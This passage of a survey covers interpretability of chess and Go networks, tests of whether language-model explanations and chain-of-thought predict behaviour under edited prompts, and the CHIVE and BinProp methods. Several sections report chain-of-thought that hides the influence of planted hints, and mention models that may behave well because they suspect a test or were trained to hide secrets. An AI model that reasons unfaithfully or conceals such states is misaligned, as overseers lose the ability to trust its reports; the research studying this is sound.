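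### Solutions that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues selected only puzzles that Leela solved, which left open what happens when it gets the move wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied this on the same network using the *logit lens*. This method cancels the contribution of every layer after a chosen one and converts the activations at that point into move probabilities. These probabilities show roughly which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

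They found 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 87% the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

Because there were 15 layers, some of the correct moves could have ranked first in one of them by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. Setting the special weight in L12H12 to zero lowered this to 1.0%, so the probability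 depended heavily on information about the follow-up.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the rate with random changes. But it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than restore overridden solutions. It makes the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves are often right in puzzles.

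Another possibility is that training taught the network to play safe in these positions. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution.

Given this result, the explanation "The network represents the rook's mate on h4, and this raises the probability of the knight move" could be true even when the network plays a different move. Evidence that a network looks ahead is therefore not enough to explain the move it chooses.

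### Newer networks

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each layer, they trained a replacement that approximates it with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square defended by the opponent's rook". The researchers can switch a feature off and see how the network's output changes. They report recovering the look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues in one example, along with more of the steps in between.

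In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network prefers another move. These are its probabilities for the top three moves in the original position, with White's g2 pawn removed, and with that pawn in place but the feature that detects it switched off.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
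| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. But removing the pawn also exposes White's king, so the other two moves may really have become worse. Switching off the feature would have the same effect if doing so makes the network treat the pawn as missing. The queen move is checkmate under the rules, but the experiment does not fully explain why the network failed to prefer it.

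They also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. On average, only about 7% of the combined set appeared in both groups, which they describe as parallel reasoning. They point out that the network's design should produce some separation, because the network computes each move's score from that move's own two squares.

Longer calculations in a chess network may not simply use more layers. Maia-3, another chess transformer, imitates human players, and its input includes the rating of the player it should imitate. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. At higher ratings, heads in deeper layers had more influence on the chosen move, even for quiet moves and blunders. The shift was not clearly different for mates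 in one, two and three moves. Litman did not test whether Maia-3 represents future moves, but the result suggests that deeper processing is not by itself a sign of looking further ahead.

### Ladders in Go

In the board game Go, the outcome of a *ladder* is easier to work out than that of most chess lines. Players place stones on a grid and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) defines a ladder as a sequence in which one player can capture stones by repeatedly threatening them, with no escape. The sequence runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, unless the defender already has a stone in its path, called a *ladder breaker*.

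A program can follow a simple ladder to its end and determine who wins. KataGo, the network in that paper, receives these results as part of its input. Leela Zero, an open-source Go network trained like AlphaGo Zero, receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so any judgement about a ladder has to come from its own layers.

Researchers tested the network on 50 pairs of boards, with a ladder breaker on only one board in each pair. The network gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it, so it was responding to the stone even though the stone could be far from the start of the ladder.

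They then used activation patching to find where the difference came from, putting activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it. Each of Leela Zero's 40 layers has 256 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Unlike in the chess experiments, the researchers had no known line from which to choose a channel in advance, but picking the best of 256 is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

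Channel 118 seems to respond to a stone that would break a ladder, whether or not a ladder is there, rather than to whether the ladder works. The researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The researchers could not have learned this from the original pairs, because every board in them had a ladder.

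## Predicting the effect of a changed prompt: CHIVE

The experiments on Leela swap activations between two runs, which requires access to the network's internal state. Anyone who can prompt a language model can intervene more simply, by changing the prompt and checking whether the response changes. A good explanation of the original response should help an observer predict the result. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation does this.

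### From an explanation to a prediction

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

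For each explanation, a language model writes related questions, and people decide which answer the explanation implies for each one. They set aside questions for which it implies nothing. Let *C* be the set of questions that remain, *h*(*x*′) the answer that a reader expects to question *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. The explanation's *precision* is the share of correct expectations:

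precision = |{*x*′ ∈ *C* : *h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)}| / |*C*|.

Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, which is higher when the questions in *C* differ more from one another. For example, a claim about what all humans eat has more varied consequences than one about what Muslims eat.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where random guessing would give 50%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings).

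Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation, both by people and by language models.

### Inserted words and planted hints

Researchers have also tested explanations by adding a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) search for words that change a model's answer when inserted into the input. In one example, the model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and must judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that the statement may or may not be true. When the researchers change the statement to "A tall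 person in a blue suit", the model answers that it contradicts the description, and gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it does not mention "blue".

The researchers tried this on three datasets with four types of model. In the worst case for each dataset, they found such a failure for 37%, 52% and 59% of all inputs. But Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion could work indirectly, by shifting a model's focus to another part of the input. In this example, "blue" might have made the model rely more on "tall", and the strange explanation would then be partly accurate. An explanation can also pass the test just by repeating the inserted word, whatever it says about that word.

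Planted hints test *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the text that a language model writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues used them in 2023, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models. Each hint pointed to an answer that the model had not chosen without the hint. For example, they told the model that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to it, its reasoning had to mention the hint to pass. At least 80% of the texts failed, whatever the model, dataset or type of hint.

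Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence on an answer. They sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of sixteen would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model. That supports their argument less than it seems to, because a user normally reads only one text. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers, sampling more texts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

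Hint tests also cover only one cause, which the experimenter already knows. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers to changed inputs. The second model's score rose by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 with closely related questions. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the two scores measure different things and Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer. But the improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one, so the training's effect was narrow even for planted hints.

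### Counterfactuals from real records

The choice of changed input can affect what a test measures. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The changed input asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer needs the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not include. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that counterfactuals should stay close to the original input.

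The researchers took their counterfactuals from tables of real records, such as records of patients with and without heart disease. A template turned each record into a short description, and the counterfactual was another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. For example, the second patient might be older and have higher cholesterol. This avoided incoherent text and impossible combinations of symptoms. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which cover medicine, business, income and moral dilemmas, and tested 18 language models.

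Five other models then predict each model's answer to the second record. They always see both records and the answer to the first, and they predict once with the explanation and once without it. If their accuracy is *A*₁ with explanations and *A*₀ without, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%.

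Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers causes some of the remaining errors, but not most of them. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, while a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have gained 77.8%.

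About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a vehicle could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take this drop as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. However, the substitute explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the network they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore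 seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

A model can also propose the counterfactual itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. The success rate rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. This does not necessarily reflect better self-knowledge, because turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one would change almost any competent classifier's answer. When told to identify the key evidence first, models made edits that overlapped more with the words people had marked as important but changed the classification less often.

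### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

All these tests start with inputs that an experimenter chose. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026, starts with surprising behaviour in ordinary use and then searches for its cause. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The system sends a model thousands of prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat. It collects 30 responses to each prompt.
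2. **Screen.** Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response. The question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, including some that test rival explanations. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the fixed question for every response.
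4. **Verify.** A model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The system keeps an investigation if the average of five scores is at least 8 out of 10.

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

floor(random × max) + min.

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses got the range wrong.

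The agent then renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b". This leaves the calculation unchanged, but the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The table below shows the results of that experiment and others on the same prompt. The last column shows whether each edit had an effect according to Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds.

| Edit to the prompt | Error rate | Change in points | Effect? |
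|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | yes |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% | −80 | yes |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | −77 | yes |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% | −70 | yes |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 | yes |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | −43 | unclear |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | unclear |
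| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | −13 | no |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | no |

The agent concluded that Gemma relied too heavily on names that suggest a lower and an upper limit. The experiments support this well, because the error mostly disappears with neutral names, partly returns with "upper" and "lower", and does not depend on the surrounding script.

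### Measured outcomes as labels

Each investigation produces up to two true and two false *claims*. Each claim is that a particular edit changes how often a particular behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of a measured change can reach 13 points, so without this gap many labels would depend on chance. The false claims are not obviously false, because each comes from a hypothesis that the agent considered worth testing.

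The researchers do not use the agent's written explanations as labels, because they expect many of them to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. The explanation for randomNum, for example, goes beyond the evidence. According to the full report, Gemma correctly identifies the range about 97% of the time when the parameters are "a" and "b". But the answer to the fixed question is also "no" when a response doesn't state the range. The experiment therefore shows that the error almost disappeared, but it doesn't show that Gemma gave the right range in 29 of 30 responses. The report also states that the names override Gemma's own mathematical reasoning, but no prompt edit tests this claim about its internal processing.

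A measured outcome does not depend on whether the agent understood it, and anyone can check it by repeating the edit. When the researchers had another agent recreate the edits from short descriptions, about 90% of the claims held up. The labels still depend partly on model judgement, since Sonnet decides whether each response shows the behaviour, but that is easier than identifying the cause.

These measurements can also refute a model's own account of its behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses (13%), close to the 14% expected if it picked two shows at random.

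### Three tools that gave no improvement

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that produce text from a model's activations. An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations, a *natural language autoencoder* describes one activation in ordinary language, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features. If these outputs help explain a behaviour, an observer who has them should predict the effects of the edits more accurately.

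The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the conversation alone and once with up to five uses of one tool. The researchers repeated the test with two other models as observers. These are the areas under the ROC curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Observer's evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
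|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any observer's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse.

The researchers tried several ways to overturn this result, but the tools still gave no improvement. They allowed 2, 5 or 10 uses of a tool, and let the observer see descriptions of 16, 32 or 64 text positions at a time. The area never changed by more than about 0.01 in these tests, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings. Finally, they repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, with and without a chain of thought, and with all 4,433 claims about Gemma instead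 of the selected ones.

Each tool led the observer to change its verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, the observer's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A relevant description can still mislead. In one failure, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default value for an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which was reasonable because xqc is one, but this made the observer less likely to believe that changing the default value would matter.

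The outputs usually described the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 claims about edits that had an effect. It found looser clues for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims about edits that had no effect. Adding these clues to the observer's original prediction raised the area by only 0.001.

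It is unclear whether the activations lack this information or the tools fail to express it. For planted hints, at least, the tools seem to be the problem. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared runs with and without a hint to establish whether the hint had caused a model's answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models. But readers of text produced from the same activations recovered little of this information, and the natural language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe's task was easier because it was trained specifically to answer this question.

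The result also doesn't apply to methods that change activations, such as the patching used on Leela. Karvonen and colleagues excluded these because an observer who could intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The measured claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about it, and trained the model to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself to rule out the possibility that it was merely learning from a more capable model.

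Both models improved substantially on new investigations and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's area under the ROC curve. They did the same on conversations from Petri, an automated tool that steers models through risky scenarios, although the training data had included no Petri conversations.

The training also carried over to planted hints. In one test, users described a personal conflict, gave their own opinion, and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its verdict would change without the user's opinion. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of the cases where it did not. The larger model never predicted a change before training and still predicted too few afterwards. It identified only 11% of the cases where the verdict changed, although its probabilities separated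 the two kinds of case much better than its answers did.

These results are better than those of earlier training on hints alone, but the models only make yes-or-no predictions about edits that someone has already thought of, and such a prediction isn't an explanation. The researchers therefore also trained the two models to write the full explanations from the investigations. They gave the two models' explanations to five other models, which predicted the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations had not helped any of the five. Training made them useful to the weakest predictors but harmful to the strongest, because the trained models confidently described specific edits and were often wrong.

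This seems to conflict with the positive result from Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since a classification from a short list of features is easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation. If so, self-explanations may be least reliable for odd mistakes of this kind, which are the behaviour people most want explained.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can use private knowledge of itself to predict its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on an equal number of claims about Llama. If either model had private knowledge, it should have learned to predict its own behaviour better than the other model did. Neither had this advantage. Li and colleagues had found such an advantage in an earlier study of the same two models, but only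 for planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when behaviour is more varied, a model may need more training data before the advantage appears.

This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because they compared written explanations from models that had no special training. A model's explanation may contain some information about that model that another model's explanation lacks, even though an outsider can learn to predict the model equally well from thousands of examples. Neither result supports treating a model as an authority on its own behaviour.

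### What a changed prompt leaves open

The result of a single edit can be consistent with several causes. If the agent had renamed only "max" in the randomNum function, the error rate would have fallen by 70 points, which would suggest that the word "max" causes the error. Renaming only "min" would have given equally strong evidence that "min" causes it. The agent needed both experiments, and the ones with other pairs of names, to show that the error depends on the combination. The agent can also miss a cause. When two phrases can substitute for each other, like the two pawns in the checkmate example, both look irrelevant if the agent deletes them one at a time. More edits can rule out more alternatives, but only those that somebody thinks to test.

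Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that is easy to explain. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects they could not reproduce. For example, the hero of a story might change from Sarah to Anna after almost any small rewording, and they did not expect anyone to predict that. Only 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remained, partly because the researchers also balanced true and false claims. The tools did no better on the full set, so the selection does not explain their failure. But the scores apply to behaviour with a fairly clear cause in the prompt, and are weaker evidence about behaviour in general.

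Nobody knows the best score an observer could achieve without running the experiments. An area of 0.81 might leave a lot of room for improvement, or the remaining cases might be unpredictable from anything an observer could read. The researchers therefore compare an observer's score with each tool to the score from the conversation alone, instead of to a perfect score. This is a fair way to rank tools, but if little improvement was possible, a tool's failure to improve the score would be weaker evidence against it.

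Some researchers recommend these tools for suggesting explanations rather than for choosing between them, but the test with claims measures only how well they help with choosing. To examine how useful they are for suggesting explanations, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older versions of Opus without naming the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result suggests that a capable model can often propose the same hypotheses without the tool.

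The most basic objection is that anyone who can run the edit does not need an explanation to predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues agree, but reply that the test is a proxy for cases nobody can check. For example, developers already use explanation tools to investigate whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even if it never wrote that down. No prompt edit cleanly removes an unspoken suspicion, so there is no measured outcome to compare with the tool's output. A tool's performance on questions with known answers should therefore raise or lower our trust in it on questions that can't be checked.

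The strength of this reply depends on how similar the two kinds of case are. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, where the observer can read it, and the difficulty is connecting it to the behaviour. An unspoken suspicion may not appear in the text, so a tool could help simply by detecting it. The same kinds of tool have done this with models that researchers had trained to hide a secret. The null result is therefore strong evidence that these tools do not reveal which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, but weaker evidence about whether they can detect something missing from the text.

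## Chess ideas tested on new positions

CHIVE checks an explanation against edits to a single prompt, but a claim about a chess idea has to hold beyond a single position. A search can settle whether "this move wins a rook" is true in one position. The claim "this move leaves the opponent's pieces passive" explains little unless players with passive pieces tend to be worse off in other lines of play too.

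Tools that check chess commentary can't yet test such claims. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split commentary into small claims. A language model then checked them with programs that report, for example, which squares a queen attacks. Six language models writing without tools got between 10.0% and 55.5% of the checkable details wrong. These figures exclude purely strategic claims, because no program can verify them. To judge strategy, the researchers compared the commentary with ideas from annotated chess books and online studies. The best model covered 58% of these ideas. Sound ideas that the annotator had not mentioned received no credit.

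Testing a single line of play can also be misleading. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 students written plans for chess puzzles and measured their chance of winning from the final position. When the opponent always played the engine's top reply, students averaged 0.604 with plans by OpenAI's o3 model and 0.573 with plans from a chess manual. When the opponent could pick whichever of three replies the student handled worst, they averaged 0.513 with o3's plans and 0.531 with the manual's. These gaps are small compared with the differences between students, but they suggest that o3's plans covered the main line better than the alternatives.

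In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (October 2026) test strategic ideas on positions that the model proposing them has not seen. They call each idea a *motif* and write it as a short program that returns True or False for any position.

### A better move and a weaker one

In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4, but Stockfish prefers a pawn move to c4. Press and Golubev ask what becomes true after the better move but not after the weaker one. If they asked only why c4 is good, the answer could list every advantage of Anand's position, most of which might remain after d4.

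The answer may appear only several moves later, so they let Stockfish play on. They chose 100 starting positions from master games in which only the best move keeps an advantage of at least 75 centipawns. That move is worth 75 to 125 centipawns, or a 57% to 61% chance of winning. The weaker move is worth between −125 and +50, and at least 75 less than the best one. Stockfish then supplies the examples:

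1. It plays the best move and continues for both sides, for at least six plies, until the position is quiet. This means that neither king is in check and no piece is obviously about to fall.
2. From there it branches into several plausible continuations, up to 12 plies long. The researchers keep 12 quiet positions in which the advantage has survived, called *positives*.
3. It does the same after the weaker move, which gives 12 *negatives* without the advantage.

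Every positive position is worth at least 75 centipawns more than every negative one, and all have the same player to move. A language model is given four positives and four negatives and must find a motif that is True for the positives and False for the negatives. It doesn't have to calculate any moves, so the task tests its ideas about positions rather than its skill at search.

### Nearby negatives

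In one test position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker move is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is correctly True for the positives and False for the negatives, but it does little to explain why one side stands better. The pawn positions are one of the accidental differences between the boards after the two moves.

To catch such accidents, Press and Golubev add eight *nearby negatives*, which the language model never sees. To make each one, they follow a continuation of the best move to a late turn of the player with the advantage, then have that player make a weaker move that loses the advantage. Stockfish makes its best reply, and the resulting position is the negative. It differs from a good position only in the last two plies, so the pawn is still on d6 and the motif returns True even though the advantage is gone.

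The idea of a near miss goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching concepts to computers, which Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) describe in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*. In Winston's world of toy blocks, an arch has two pillars with a gap between them and a roof across the top. Two touching pillars under a roof are a *near miss*, because only the gap is missing. A tower of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that a learner can't tell which of them matters. Similarly, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests descriptions of a language model's internal features on sentences close to those that activate each feature, because the descriptions tend to be too broad.

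Nearby negatives can also penalise a good explanation. The last two plies never include a capture or a promotion, so a nearby negative contains exactly the same pieces as the good position it branched from. A motif that only counts material therefore gives the same result for both. A motif that describes a lasting advantage can fail too. Suppose the best move weakens Black's pawns, and White later loses the advantage by misplacing a queen. Black's pawns are still weak, and this may still be why the first move was good, but the motif "Black's pawns are weak" will be wrong on the nearby negative. The test therefore favours ideas that appear and disappear with the advantage, which is more than we would normally ask of an explanation of one move.

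### The lowest of three accuracies

The researchers score a motif on 24 positions that the model has not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the shares of correct answers in the three groups, the *generalisation score* is

min(*A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃).

Here is the calculation for the pawn on d6 and for a sounder motif, with invented counts.

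| Motif | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Nearby negatives correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Black's pieces are tied to passive defence | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

An average of the three accuracies would give the first motif 0.67, which looks respectable for an accident. The minimum gives it nothing.

A program that answered at random would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 0.35, so a score of zero is worse than guessing. A motif that is True everywhere scores 0. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on closely related boards, so a poor one is often wrong about a whole group and scores below random guessing. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that a method has explained 30% of the moves. Comparisons between methods are more informative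 than a single score.

### How BinProp finds motifs

The simplest approach is to show a language model the eight boards and ask for three motifs. BinProp (short for "binary properties") first builds a library of motifs and tests them on far more data. Press and Golubev collected 200,000 positions from games by strong players on Lichess. In half of them the player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half behind by as much. The loop runs for 100 rounds:

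1. A language model proposes a motif as a Python function.
2. The evaluator runs the function on the positions and measures its *separation*, Δ = P(True | winning) − P(True | losing).
3. It rejects the motif if the separation is not above one percentage point.
4. It also rejects the motif if more than 70% of the winning positions where it is True already satisfy some other motif in the library. If the new motif has the larger separation, it replaces the old one instead.
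5. The model receives the result, often with positions where the motif failed, and tries again.

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true for 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a separation of 56 points. "Opponent pieces tied to passive defence", which Claude Opus 5 proposed, has a separation of 6.6 points.

To explain a particular move, BinProp also checks whether a motif applies to it, using a score called *fit*. Across the eight visible boards, fit is the lower of two shares: the share of positives where the motif is True and the share of negatives where it is False. BinProp ranks the motifs by separation times fit and takes the top three. The evaluation then excludes any of these with a fit below 50%, unless all three fall below it.

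This product favours common ideas over ones that fit better. If the passive-defence motif fits all eight boards, it gets 0.066 × 1 = 0.066. Opus 5's motif for a material lead has a separation of 48.4 points, so with a fit of only 50% it gets 0.484 × 0.5 = 0.242 and ranks first. When the researchers compared selection rules for four models, the product did not consistently beat a random choice among motifs with a fit of at least 50%. The 50% minimum mattered much more. Without it, ranking Qwen3.5's motifs by separation alone lowered the average score from 0.178 to 0.016.

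### How the eight models scored

These are the average scores over the 100 starting positions.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.102 | 0.174 |

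BinProp raised the average from 0.079 to 0.235. Only DeepSeek's gain could plausibly be chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.088) includes zero. Fable 5 was the worst model with direct prompting and the best with BinProp.

With direct prompting, the models mostly wrote motifs based on details of the eight boards. In one position, Fable 5's motif checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5, and one from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both were True on every nearby negative and scored 0. One exception was another Opus 5 motif, which scored 0.875. It was True if White had pushed a pawn past the middle of the board while Black had no knights or bishops on White's side.

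It is less clear which part of BinProp produces the improvement. In shorter runs with about the same amount of text, each done only once, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored higher when they proposed each motif without feedback. When Press and Golubev repeated the comparison three times with four models, feedback helped GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3 but not DeepSeek. Much of the benefit may come from having many motifs to choose from and checking each against the boards.

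For each position, the researchers also picked the best of the selected motifs from all eight models in hindsight. This gave 0.660, which they take as a sign that better selection could help. But there were up to 24 motifs to choose from, and the best of 24 random programs would average about 0.60 by luck alone.

BinProp improved every model's score in Go and shogi too. In draughts it helped seven models, but Fable 5 fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

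### Titled players and Stockfish as judges

Press and Golubev asked fifteen titled players, including three International Masters and nine FIDE Masters, to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one made with BinProp and one with direct prompting. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. They did not know the methods or the scores.

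| Questions | Choices | BinProp preferred | Higher score preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 60.8% |
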